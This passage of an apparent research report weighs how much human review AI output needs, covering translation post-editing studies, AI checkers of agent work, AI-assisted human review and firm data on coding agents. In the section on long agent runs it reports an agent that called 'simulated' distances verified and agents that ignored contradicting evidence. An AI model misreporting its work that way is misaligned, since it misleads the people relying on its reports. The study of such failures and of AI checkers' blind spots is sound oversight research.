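HTER is easy to calculate, but it doesn't count the time spent reading. If an editor spends five minutes confirming that a difficult sentence is correct, that sentence scores zero. The score also depends on who does the editing. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators working on specialised texts had an average HTER of 8.0, while experts in language technology scored more than 10 points higher on the same task. One possible reason is that the translators knew the usual post-editing guidelines.

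Edit distance is a poor guide to editing time. Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, compared edit distance with speed in 12,641 post-editing jobs at TranslateMedia, a translation company. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that more editing always goes with lower speed, the correlation was −0.37 for edits to machine output. It was −0.19 when Terribile included edits to sentences that the company's software had retrieved from earlier translations.

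### How much time post-editing saved

Studies usually report the percentage gain in words per hour, which is larger than the percentage of time saved. An editor who works 74 percent faster needs 43 percent less time. At least one later paper mistakenly cites that 74 percent as a reduction in time.

The figure comes from *A Productivity Test of Statistical Machine Translation Post-Editing* (Plitt and Masselot, 2010), which tested twelve professional translators at the software company Autodesk. Over two days, they translated 144,648 words from English into French, Italian, German or Spanish, first without machine translation and then by correcting its output. The machine translation system was statistical, meaning that it learned from earlier translations which phrases correspond to each other. Autodesk's quality team, who did not know which texts had been machine translated first, flagged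 errors in fewer of the corrected sentences than of those translated without the machine.

Green, Heer and Manning (2013), in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, ran a more tightly controlled experiment with 16 translators each for Arabic, French and German. Everyone translated the same 27 English sentences, and some, chosen at random, came with a suggestion from Google Translate. Post-editing was faster in all three languages, and raters ranked the results higher. However, six of the 16 German translators were faster on average without the suggestions.

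Later studies used neural systems, which produce more fluent text. Toral, Wieling and Way (2018), in *Post-editing Effort of a Novel With Statistical and Neural Machine Translation*, had six literary translators work on a chapter of the fantasy novel *Warbreaker*, from English into Catalan. Läubli, Amrhein and colleagues (2019), in *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation*, tested four in-house translators at a Swiss bank. This was a demanding test of machine translation, because the translators working without it still had the bank's database of earlier translations and its list of terms.

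Sarti and colleagues compared languages by having 18 translators each translate the same English texts into Arabic, Dutch, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian or Vietnamese. Terribile's data cover ordinary commercial work from 2019 to 2021, when 879 linguists handled 90 million words across 11 language pairs.

| Study | Texts and system | Gain in words per hour | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plitt and Masselot | Software content, statistical | 74% | 43% |
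| Toral and colleagues | Novel, statistical | 18% | 15% |
| Toral and colleagues | Novel, neural | 36% | 26% |
| Läubli and colleagues | Banking, German to French | 60% | 37% |
| Läubli and colleagues | Banking, German to Italian | 9% | 8% |
| Sarti and colleagues | General texts, Google Translate, six languages | 32% to 119% | 24% to 54% |
| Sarti and colleagues | General texts, open-source system, six languages | 10% to 95% | 9% to 49% |
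| Terribile | Mostly marketing, neural, 11 language pairs | 66% | 40% |

These gains come from systems built in 2021 or earlier, and today's are better. But better translations do not always save much more time. Sarti and colleagues found large gains from replacing a medium-quality system with a high-quality one. They also cite an earlier English-to-Czech study in which small improvements to an already good system saved editors little additional time.

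Gains also varied widely around these averages. At Autodesk, individual gains ranged from 20 to 131 percent, and slower translators tended to gain more. At TranslateMedia, post-editing raised average speed by 130 percent from English to French but lowered it by 7 percent from English to Swedish. It appeared to raise speed by 18 percent from English to Polish, but 11 percent of those jobs had extremely high recorded speeds. In the rest, post-editors were slower on average than people translating from scratch.

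TranslateMedia and its clients chose which texts to post-edit, partly based on how well the machine translated them. The 66 percent gain may therefore be higher than it would have been for randomly chosen texts.

Timing translators is more reliable than asking them whether machine translation sped them up. All 18 translators in the six-language study worked faster with machine translation, but four thought it had slowed them down. Sarti and colleagues suggest that a few very bad translations shaped these four translators' impressions more than the typical ones did.

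### Repairing instead of redoing

The break-even condition for delegation assumed that a user who finds a failure does the whole task again. Translators rarely have to start over. For Ukrainian and Vietnamese, they left only about 3 percent of Google Translate's sentences unchanged. If they had retranslated every other sentence from scratch, Google Translate could have saved them at most about 3 percent of their work, even if checking took no time. They repaired the sentences instead, which saved 42 percent of their time in Ukrainian and 24 percent in Vietnamese.

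Some of those edits were probably matters of taste, so the machine's true success rate may have been higher than 3 percent. Even so, an output that fails a strict pass-or-fail test can still save a lot of work if its faults are small and easy to fix in place. Such an output counts as a failure when measuring a time horizon. An agent's report with a few wrong figures could likewise save a lot of work, but one based on the wrong dataset would not.

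### A minimum cost for every word

Most post-editing time goes on reading and thinking. Plitt and Masselot counted any gap of more than a second between keystrokes as a pause, and pauses made up 90 percent of post-editing time, compared with 81 percent of the time when people translated from scratch. Machine translation cut typing time by 70 percent but pause time by only 31 percent, so the pauses in post-editing alone lasted about 56 percent as long as the whole job would have taken from scratch.

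Toral and colleagues found a similar pattern with the novel. Translators who post-edited the neural system's output paused 42 percent less often, but their pauses were 25 percent longer. These figures imply that total pause time fell by a little over a quarter, about as much as total working time did.

A post-editor has to read both the translation and the original, even when the translation is perfect. A fluent sentence may leave out a "not" or give the wrong dose of a drug, and the post-editor can catch the mistake only by checking the original. Terribile estimated the highest possible post-editing speed from the time it takes to read both. People read ordinary text at up to 330 words a minute, or 19,800 an hour. Reading both versions halves that to 9,900 words an hour, before any corrections. Terribile thought linguists would read more slowly because they have to look for mistakes.

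Translators at TranslateMedia typically translated 330 to 820 words an hour from scratch. Reading both versions at the maximum speed would therefore take 3 to 8 percent as long as translating. If someone reads the work in full, the review share can't fall below this limit, however good the machine becomes. Reading time also grows in proportion to the number of words, so better machine translation lowers the share towards the limit but leaves the review exponent at about 1.

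The second linguist's revision gives a more realistic estimate because it consists mainly of checking a finished translation. Revisers of human translations typically worked at 1,200 to 3,870 words an hour. Revision took 21 to 28 percent as long as translation, based on comparing the lower ends of the two speed ranges and then the upper ends. This is close to the 27 percent review share in GDPval, although the tasks are very different. The revision figures include time spent making corrections but exclude any period of more than two minutes without activity in the software, such as when a reviser looks up a term elsewhere.

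Revision of post-edited texts was 38 percent faster still. Terribile suggests that those texts may have been easier or better translated, or that revisers may have taken less care with them. The company's records do not show which of these explains the difference.

### Can software show editors where to look?

Editors could read less if software reliably marked likely errors. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with medical abstracts and social media posts translated from English into Italian and Dutch. Twenty-four professionals edited the same texts. Some saw no highlights, some saw highlights from one of two automatic methods, and the rest saw highlights on words that at least two of three other translators had changed.

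None of the highlights, including those based on people's judgment, made editors consistently faster. On medical texts, two thirds of the editors who had used highlights were slower with them than without, taking up to twice as long. The same proportion were faster with highlights on social media posts, working up to three times as fast. The researchers suspect that highlights in medical texts prompted slow checks of terminology, whereas many of the problems in social media posts were matters of style that were quick to fix.

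The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers and negated statements, and editors with highlights corrected 16 to 20 percent more of them. Yet most editors said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

The highlights also missed too much for editors to skip the unmarked text. Even those based on people's judgment covered only about half of the text that editors later changed. Some editors said they had stopped relying on the highlights and checked every sentence. Highlights would cut reading time only if editors could trust that the unmarked text was safe to ignore, which is much harder to achieve than marking some of the errors.

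### What happens as texts get longer

Plitt and Masselot measured how editing time grows with the length of a sentence. For sentences of up to 35 words, their fitted lines come to roughly

post-editing time = 3 seconds + 3 seconds per word

translation time = 12 seconds + 4.6 seconds per word

A five-word sentence takes 18 seconds to post-edit and 35 to translate from scratch, a ratio of 51 percent. A 35-word sentence takes 108 seconds to post-edit and 175 to translate, a ratio of 62 percent. Post-editing time therefore grows roughly as translation time to the power of 1.1. This is a rare case in which researchers timed people on the same kind of task with and without machine output, at several lengths.

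The exponent exceeds 1 mainly because translating even a very short sentence from scratch takes a large fixed amount of time. If these lines hold, the ratio would level off at about 64 percent as sentences get longer. The ratio may be higher for very long sentences, since they slowed post-editing more than translation, but few sentences in the test had more than 35 words.

The range of task lengths is also tiny compared with that of the tasks used to measure time horizons, because no sentence on these lines takes more than three minutes to translate. The simplest estimate for a document is the sum of its sentences' times, which gives an exponent of 1.

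That sum leaves out the work of checking consistency. The translator of a fantasy novel has to use the same name for an invented kind of magic in chapter 2 and chapter 40. A sentence that is well translated on its own can still use the wrong name. An editor with a glossary can look up each name in one place, so the checking time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the book. Without a glossary, the editor may have to search everything that came before, and each search takes longer as the book goes on.

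Most experiments could not measure this effort. Green and colleagues did not let translators see the whole document or return to a sentence they had submitted. Sarti and colleagues used extracts of three to five sentences for their six-language comparison. Toral and colleagues divided their chapter into jobs of ten sentences, and the sentences in Autodesk's test were often not consecutive.

The bank translators worked on longer texts, of about 1,000 words each, in their usual software. Expert raters scored cohesion, meaning how well the sentences connect, 0.25 points lower on a six-point scale when translators had used machine translation. The difference was the same for French and Italian. This is weak evidence of a problem, because Läubli and colleagues had only four translators and overall quality was equal or slightly better with machine translation.

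Large language models can take in far longer passages than earlier systems, but that has not solved the consistency problem. According to the survey *Beyond the Sentence* (2025), models that translate a document sentence by sentence often produce inconsistent text. In response, some researchers have given the model a memory that carries information from one part of the document to the next. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) tested language models as the post-editors. Their corrections were about as good as people's, but did not reliably improve when the models were given the whole document. The experiment did not time human editors, so it doesn't show how much reading a person would still have to do to vouch for the result.

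### Pay, and how much checking to buy

Better machine translation has led firms to use post-editing for more demanding work. TranslateMedia held post-edited texts to the same quality standard as human translations, and 86 percent of its post-editing was on marketing texts that clients would publish. Industry data cited by Terribile suggest that post-editing was already the main way of translating by 2020. At TranslateMedia, however, human translation still accounted for almost three quarters of the words Terribile analysed.

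Light post-editing takes less work than full post-editing because the editor can leave clumsy sentences alone. It saves less time on reading than on rewriting, since an editor who wants to catch a missing "not" still has to compare the translation with the original. A user can skip that comparison only by accepting some undetected errors, perhaps after checking a sample. That may be reasonable for an internal memo but not for the instructions on a medicine. These studies do not measure how the balance between light and full post-editing changed as machine translation improved.

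Some firms set post-editors' pay by edit distance. Terribile argues against this because edit distance is only weakly related to how long the editing takes. Paying this way would also cut editors' hourly pay as machines improve. Suppose a better system halves the number of edits and a firm halves the fee. If editors spend 10 percent of their time typing, halving the typing saves them 5 percent of their time. To earn as much per hour as before, they would also have to halve the time they spend reading and thinking.

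Basing editors' pay on edits could also affect quality, because editors earn nothing extra for reading carefully. They can maintain their hourly income by reading faster or making unnecessary changes. A company would create the same incentives if it paid people for each fault they found in an agent's work.

### How far the comparison holds

Translation is easier to check than much of what agents do because the editor can see from the original text what almost every sentence should convey. Someone reviewing an agent's plan to enter a new market has no original to check it against. They have to decide what a good plan would contain, and may not notice that the agent left out an important competitor.

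Translation errors also tend not to spread. A mistranslated sentence on page 3 leaves most sentences on page 50 unaffected, whereas in many long agent tasks an early error spoils the later steps. In METR's terms, a 100,000-word translation is closer to thousands of short tasks than to one long one. At the speeds recorded for *Warbreaker* (503 words an hour from scratch and 685 with the neural system), a text of that length would take about 200 hours to translate and 146 to post-edit. But the machine could do most of the translation even if it couldn't complete any task that takes a person more than a few minutes.

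For these reasons, an exponent of about 1 is probably optimistic for agent work in which the parts depend on each other and a person has to check everything. The review share transfers less well to agent work, where it could be higher or lower. A translation is about as long as its original, so a job that takes twice as long usually produces twice as much to read. In debugging, the amount to read may have little to do with the length of the task.

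Rewriting an existing program in another programming language is the agent task that most resembles translation. The reviewer can compare each function with the original and, unlike a translator, can also run both versions on the same inputs to see whether the results match.

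## Experiments in which AI checks AI work

Someone who moves a program to a new language can run the old and new versions side by side, but most agent work has nothing to compare it with. If a test suite can't cover the work either, another AI model could check it. This might save human time by filtering out failures before a person sees them, or by letting the person read less of each output. Filtering raises the success rate but leaves the review share unchanged. The review exponent falls only if the part left for people grows more slowly than the task.

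Researchers have tried three main designs for AI checkers. A critic reads an output and lists its apparent faults. A tester also writes and runs programs to see whether the output works. An investigator picks out individual claims, such as a revenue figure in a report, and checks each one against the source files.

### How much a checker improves what gets through

Suppose an agent produces 100 outputs and 50 are faulty. A checker that catches 90 percent of the faulty ones and rejects no good ones lets through 50 good outputs and 5 faulty ones, so the accepted batch is about 91 percent correct. False alarms hardly change this figure. If the checker also rejected a fifth of the good outputs, the batch would still be about 89 percent correct, but ten good outputs would be discarded.

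With the same checker, a smaller share of accepted outputs is correct on longer tasks, because more of the outputs it checks are faulty. At five times the 50 percent horizon, where roughly one attempt in five succeeds, only 71 percent of accepted outputs are correct. Using them without a human check then saves labour only if a failure creates less than 3.5 times the work of the task, compared with 11 times when 91 percent are correct.

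In practice, AI reviewers can miss far more than 10 percent of faults. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave 90 agent-written code changes to three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models, which could run the code and write their own tests. All the changes were for Django, a framework for building websites, and all had passed a benchmark's tests. Stronger tests and a recheck of the results put 55 of them down as wrong. The models reviewed each change at several effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering:

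| Model and effort | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 67% | 6% | $0.04 |
| Opus, high | 45% | 6% | $0.12 |
| Sonnet, low | 65% | 6% | $0.02 |
| Sonnet, high | 49% | 9% | $0.05 |
| Haiku, low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Haiku, high | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

If half of all incoming changes were wrong, about 68 percent of those that Opus accepted at high effort would be correct.

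These miss rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because every wrong change in the sample had already passed one set of tests. The stronger tests may also have been too strict. A Claude model judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the failing test checked behaviour that the original request did not require, so the reviewers may have been right to accept some of them. Two of the three researchers belong to a project that uses AI reviewers to approve code, but they concluded that no setting was a strong safeguard.

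Zhong, Noei and colleagues found in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) that developers in real projects adopted 16.6 percent of the code suggestions AI agents made in reviews, a significantly lower share than for human reviewers' suggestions. Developers can ignore correct suggestions, so the rest weren't necessarily false alarms, but someone still has to read each one.

AI reviewers do especially badly on some kinds of material, such as files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), two AI tools, OpenCode and Claude, caught only 3.9 and 3.2 percent of the concerns that human reviewers had raised about such files. OpenCode praised one file's description of the folder structure even though the file referred to a folder that did not exist.

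### VeriHarness: ten attempts, checked claim by claim

*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI investigator on long tasks in fields such as banking, law and software. An agent made ten separate attempts at each task, using a folder of source files to produce a report, a spreadsheet or code. The same model, acting as the investigator, then checked the attempts without seeing the correct answers or the grading criteria.

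The checking has three stages, each with a fresh copy of the model. The first copy looks for contradictions between the attempts and searches the files for evidence to resolve them. The second tries to disprove claims that all the attempts share and looks for requirements that all of them miss. The third reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and corrects it.

In the paper's example, two attempts take a company's revenue from a draft report and give 100 million dollars. A third uses the final report and gives 120 million dollars. A majority vote would choose 100 million. The first copy finds that the final report replaced the draft, and the second copy finds that the currency should be euros, which all three attempts got wrong.

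Zhang and colleagues ran the system on five benchmarks with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The average scores, out of 100, were:

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Same model and tools, without the VeriHarness procedure | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
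| VeriHarness, choosing and correcting | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best of the ten attempts, according to the grader | 62.7 | 63.1 |

About half of the improvement from choosing among attempts came from access to the files, and the rest came from the procedure and its written checking instructions. Choosing with VeriHarness still achieved less than a third of the gain possible from always picking the best attempt.

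The largest improvement was for Opus on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional tasks, where the success rate rose from 35.8 to 47.5 percent. If reviewing a task takes 20 percent of the labour of doing it, a user who delegated each task once would save about 28 percent of the labour instead of 16 percent. But more than half of the AI's work would still be wrong, so a person would have to check all of it.

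Choosing an attempt costs $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Opus, and correcting it costs about three times as much. Producing the attempts is more expensive, at roughly $40 for every ten. The whole set of about 26,000 cost more than $100,000.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on having ten attempts, adds delay and does not score individual attempts. They also tested only models that checked their own work. VeriHarness produces a record of the evidence for each change and a list of claims it could not settle, which might help a person decide where to look. The experiment did not test whether this record makes human review faster.

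### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A common objection to AI checking is that a model may overlook errors it would have made itself. Catalini and colleagues assumed a large penalty for this in their economic model, and VeriHarness provides some measurements. When all ten of Opus's attempts on APEX-Agents agreed on a claim, the claim was wrong 34 percent of the time. Choosing among attempts raised the score by 6.1 points on tasks where the answers differed, but by only 0.6 points where all ten gave the same answer.

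The copy of the model that challenged shared claims never rejected a claim that all ten attempts had right, but it also accepted shared errors. In about 70 percent of these cases, it had checked a correct intermediate result and missed an error in a later step.

Shared errors greatly reduce the benefit of checking in the example with 50 good and 50 faulty outputs. Suppose the checker misses every faulty output that contains a shared error and catches 90 percent of the others. The table also shows the effect of using three checkers that all have the same blind spots but otherwise make independent mistakes, and accepting only what all three approve:

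| Faulty outputs with a shared error | Accepted outputs that are correct, one checker | Accepted outputs that are correct, three checkers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 78% | 83% |
| 40% | 68% | 71% |
| 60% | 61% | 62% |

Adding checkers is very effective against mistakes they make independently but does nothing about mistakes they share. When Opus reviewed 20 of the Django changes a second time at high effort, it gave each one the same verdict as before. Shen and colleagues also had all three Claude models review three further changes at each of three effort settings. Two of those changes were wrong, and all 18 reviews of those two accepted the code.

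A model from another company might miss different errors, but there is little evidence so far. In *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), one provider's model reviewed code written by another's, and the author model then decided what to change. None of the 40 completed runs ended with a different result on the hidden tests. The experiment used only 12 programming problems, too few to rule out a benefit.

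In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate human and AI reviewers' criticisms of 82 research papers. The AI reviewers were models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The best of them, GPT-5.2, scored higher than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The criticisms from two AI reviewers overlapped 21 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for two human reviewers. Some overlap is harmless, because two good reviewers should both notice a serious flaw, but a second AI reviewer is likely to add fewer new criticisms than a second person would.

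### Where errors enter long runs

A checker can also work while the agent is still running. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. A Claude model read each run in full and identified the earliest error that led to the failure. In the main set of 88 runs, the median error occurred 18 percent of the way through. If the same proportion held for a 160-hour task, the error would come at about hour 29, and a checker that waited until the end would find it only after the agent had worked for more than 130 further hours.

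In 72 percent of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but the agents rarely acted on it. One agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms it was checking as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of runs, but no response fully corrected it. The agents typically made a new plan but kept the mistaken belief.

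Wang and colleagues estimated which safeguards could have caught each error:

- An independent AI judge that read the ignored evidence could have caught 74 percent.
- A fixed statement of the task and its limits could have caught 67 percent.
- Checking beliefs against the outside world before acting could have caught 43 percent.
- Tests could have caught 21 percent.

In ten runs, the agents made errors in passing on the task, before the work had properly begun. For example, a managing agent gave its team a garbled version of the question. A checker that saw only the garbled version could approve a correct answer to the wrong question, so it needs the user's original request.

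These percentages are best read as upper limits. Nobody reran the tasks with the safeguards in place, and a judge with access to the evidence may still overlook it, as the agents did. The study also included only failures, so it can't show how often a judge would interrupt a run that was going well. Most of the runs were short, typically about 10 or 30 steps.

### Do people check faster with AI help?

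*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest time saving. Sixty-six law students checked whether debt collection cases met seven legal requirements. Some, chosen at random, saw an AI system's recommendations with links to the relevant passages in the court files. These students were 25.9 percent faster on the average requirement and 6 percent more accurate. They sometimes followed wrong recommendations but caught most of them.

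A saving of that size would cut a 20 percent review share to about 15 percent. It would lower the exponent only if the saving grew with the length of the work. It might, because AI help saved the most time on requirements that involved searching many pages for a particular fact, but Worledge and colleagues did not compare files of different lengths.

AI help has been less useful in code review. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted problems in small programs and had 29 developers review them. Developers who started from a GPT-4 review did not find a greater number of serious problems or save time. Even a review that correctly listed every planted problem saved no time, because the developers had to check each comment against the code. They also concentrated on the places the AI review mentioned, so they could overlook problems it missed.

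Extra AI output can slow reviewers down. In a randomised trial at Meta, described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviewers who saw AI-written fixes for the problems they had raised spent 5.5 percent longer looking at each change. They felt responsible for checking the fixes as well. The slowdown disappeared when Meta hid the fixes from reviewers by default.

People save much more time if they don't have to check everything. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7 percent of them correctly, and a majority vote of human raters judged 80.6 percent correctly. When people judged only the 15 percent of sentences the AI was least confident about, and the AI judged the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3 percent. Showing people the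 AI's search results and quotations raised it to 91.3 percent.

Raters who saw the AI's verdict along with its reasoning or confidence tended to follow that verdict when it was wrong. Once raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the full analysis with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

Sending 15 percent of sentences to people cuts human checking by 85 percent, but the exponent stays the same unless that percentage changes with document length. The figures imply that the AI was wrong about roughly one in 13 of the sentences that no person checked.

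### Judging the checker instead of the work

If people stop reading most outputs, their job becomes judging how far to trust the AI checker. Jain and colleagues expect human judgments to remain necessary for evaluating AI raters. For large batches of similar work, people could save a great deal of time by reading only a random sample of the outputs the checker accepted, as in document review. If a sample of 59 contains no faults, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of all the accepted outputs are faulty, however many there are.

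Review time still grows with task length. If reviewing a task takes 20 percent as long as doing it, reviewing 59 eight-hour tasks takes about 94 hours, while reviewing 59 month-long tasks takes nearly 1,900 hours, or about a year of full-time work. A firm that commissions only one month-long project has no batch to sample. It could measure the checker on shorter tasks, but the miss rate might be higher on longer ones. It could also plant known faults in an output and count how many the checker finds, but the planted faults may not resemble those that agents produce.

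In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47 percent said AI agents at their organisations check their own work (Kerner, 2026). CodeRabbit, which sells an AI review tool, sponsored the survey. 74 percent of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies the problems an AI tool flags. This helps people identify false alarms, but they can find problems the tool missed only by looking at code it did not flag.

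In the same survey, 82 percent said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code, so AI review mostly adds to human reading instead of replacing it. In another survey, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes than developers who didn't. This doesn't prove that AI review saves no time, because the developers with the largest backlogs may be the most likely to use it.

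## Software firms: how review hours limit output

As long as people review most AI-written code, a software firm can finish work only as fast as its reviewers can check the code. In two large studies of developers who adopted AI tools, the amount of code they wrote grew several times as much as the amount of finished software. Review explains part of that gap, but probably not all.

### Amdahl's law and the reviewer's week

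In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation has limited value if the rest runs at its old speed. Amdahl's law applies equally well to labour. If a share f of the original hours becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, output per hour rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a team spends 20 percent of its hours checking work and 80 percent producing it. If AI makes production twice as fast, output per person rises by a factor of 1.7. If production becomes ten times as fast, the factor is 3.6. If production were instant, the team would spend all its hours checking, and output would rise by a factor of 5. It couldn't rise further because each piece of work would still take as long to check as before.

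The real limit is usually lower, because deciding what to build, explaining it to the agent and attending meetings also take time that AI may not reduce. If these tasks took another 20 percent of the original hours, output could rise by a factor of 2.5 at most. If half of the AI's outputs pass, each accepted piece takes two checks on average, which alone would lower the fivefold limit to 2.5. With both the extra tasks and the repeated checks, the limit is about 1.7.

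A similar calculation gives the amount of work that one reviewer can handle. If a reviewer spends H hours a week checking, the review share is r and a fraction p of outputs pass, the accepted work comes to

H × p / r

task-hours a week. Thirty hours of review at a 10 percent share cover 300 task-hours, which is what 7.5 people produce in 40-hour weeks. If only half of the outputs pass, the accepted work is equivalent to 3.75 people. Other review shares give these numbers of full-time workers:

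| Review share | All outputs pass | Half of outputs pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| 20% | 3.75 | 1.9 |
| 27% (the GDPval average) | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |

If checking an output takes 50 percent as long as doing the task by hand, and half of the outputs pass, 30 hours of checking yield 30 task-hours of accepted work. This is the break-even condition, since the reviewer could have done the same work by hand in that time.

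The agents' speed doesn't appear in the formula. If agents submit more changes than people can check, the surplus waits. For example, if reviewers can check 100 changes a week and 120 arrive, 200 will be waiting after ten weeks, and a new change will wait two weeks for review.

### What happened at firms that adopted agents

The most detailed evidence about firms comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). They used records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams' activity. The August 2026 version of the paper covers 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, with about 300 million events such as code changes, completed tasks and meetings.

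Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted a tool with changes over the same months at firms that had not. This comparison measures the effect of AI only if the two groups would have changed similarly without the tools. Chen and Stratton consider that plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delay adoption by different amounts at different firms, for reasons mostly unrelated to how fast a firm is growing.

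Early AI assistants, which suggest code as a developer types or answer questions in a chat, had small effects. Agents increased lines of code by 30 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved issues in Jira, a task-tracking program. Teams resolve an issue once its code is in use. The increase in resolved issues was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12 percent.

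Firms might have resolved the same number of issues but taken on bigger ones. To test this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time. This makes the result on finished work more convincing, but it also means the study can't show how checking time grows with task length, because the tasks were not getting longer.

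The November 2026 version adds data up to August. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises its results, and Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, gives the August figures on review. The estimated effects of adopting agents are:

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
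| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time per pull request | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Resolved issues | No significant rise | +13.7% (borderline) |

The November estimate for resolved issues is above the upper bound from the August data. The benefit may be growing, since agents improved during the extra five months, but the set of firms also changed. Even in the November version, finished work grew less than a third as much as lines of code.

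All these figures are averages for whole firms, including developers who rarely used the tools, so the gains for someone who works with an agent all day are probably larger.

### Why reviews took longer

In the August version, review time rose by 49 percent while the size of pull requests did not change significantly, so longer changes do not seem to explain the increase. According to Pipeline Mag, reviewers also asked for changes in about 25 percent of pull requests, up from 13 percent. This suggests that agents' drafts contain more problems than people's drafts of the same size.

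Extra rounds of review explain only part of the delay. If every request for changes led to one more round, the average number of rounds would rise 11 percent, from 1.13 to 1.25. The rest of the 49 percent delay would have to come from longer rounds or longer waits between them.

Firms may also have become stricter. A junior engineer at one company told Chen and Stratton that it had started requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages. Only one senior colleague could approve changes on the engineer's project, and that person looked at them about once a week. Under such a rule, review takes longer and reviewers ask for more changes, even if the code is as good as before.

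The November version reports waiting time and review time separately. Pull requests waited 59.9 percent longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5 percent longer. But GitHub records when people comment on a change and approve it, not how long they spend reading, so a review that starts on Monday and ends on Wednesday may have taken only an hour of work.

Another estimate in the paper suggests that much of the increase was delay. Reviewing labour rose by 43.4 percent, while the number of pull requests rose by 35.7 percent. Labour per line of code hardly changed, and labour per pull request rose by only about 6 percent if both figures are right.

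That is what one would expect if twice as much code takes twice as long to review. But firms mostly received more pull requests, not much larger ones, so this doesn't show that a single change with twice as much code takes only twice as long to review.

The extra effort seems to have kept quality from falling. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer. Woodruff, a software developer, had argued that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it unread, but he withdrew that claim after reading the paper. He still cautioned that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that the number of bug reports in Jira is a poor measure of how often software fails in use.

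### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 individual developers instead of firms. They combined public records from GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools.

Demirer and colleagues paired each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They went back a year because many developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. Developers also tend to try new tools when they are about to be busy, which would exaggerate the tools' apparent effect, so the researchers ran the same comparison for two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on the number of commits (saved sets of changes). Adopting Docker, a tool for packaging programs, was followed by a lasting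 increase of 23 percent, compared with 109 percent for interactive AI agents.

The study covers three kinds of AI tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write code under the developer's supervision, and autonomous agents take on a whole task and return a pull request. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column combines the three effects as a multiple of the original level:

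| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 3.9× |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5× |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | none | 1.3× |

A release is a version of a program packaged for users. Autonomous agents cannot publish one, so Demirer and colleagues count the agents' effect on releases as zero.

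The combined figures are sums of separate estimates. The autocomplete users adopted their tools in 2022 and the agent users adopted theirs in 2025, so the 17.3 figure was not measured in any one group of developers. The percentages also weight every developer equally, and the gains were largest for those who had been least active. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217 percent among the least active quarter and by 62 percent among the most active.

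Lines of code probably rose more than commits partly because agents tend to write more lines than people do for the same purpose. That can't explain why pull requests rose so much more than releases. But a release can contain any number of improvements, so a developer who publishes a new version every month and doubles the number of features in each would show no increase in releases.

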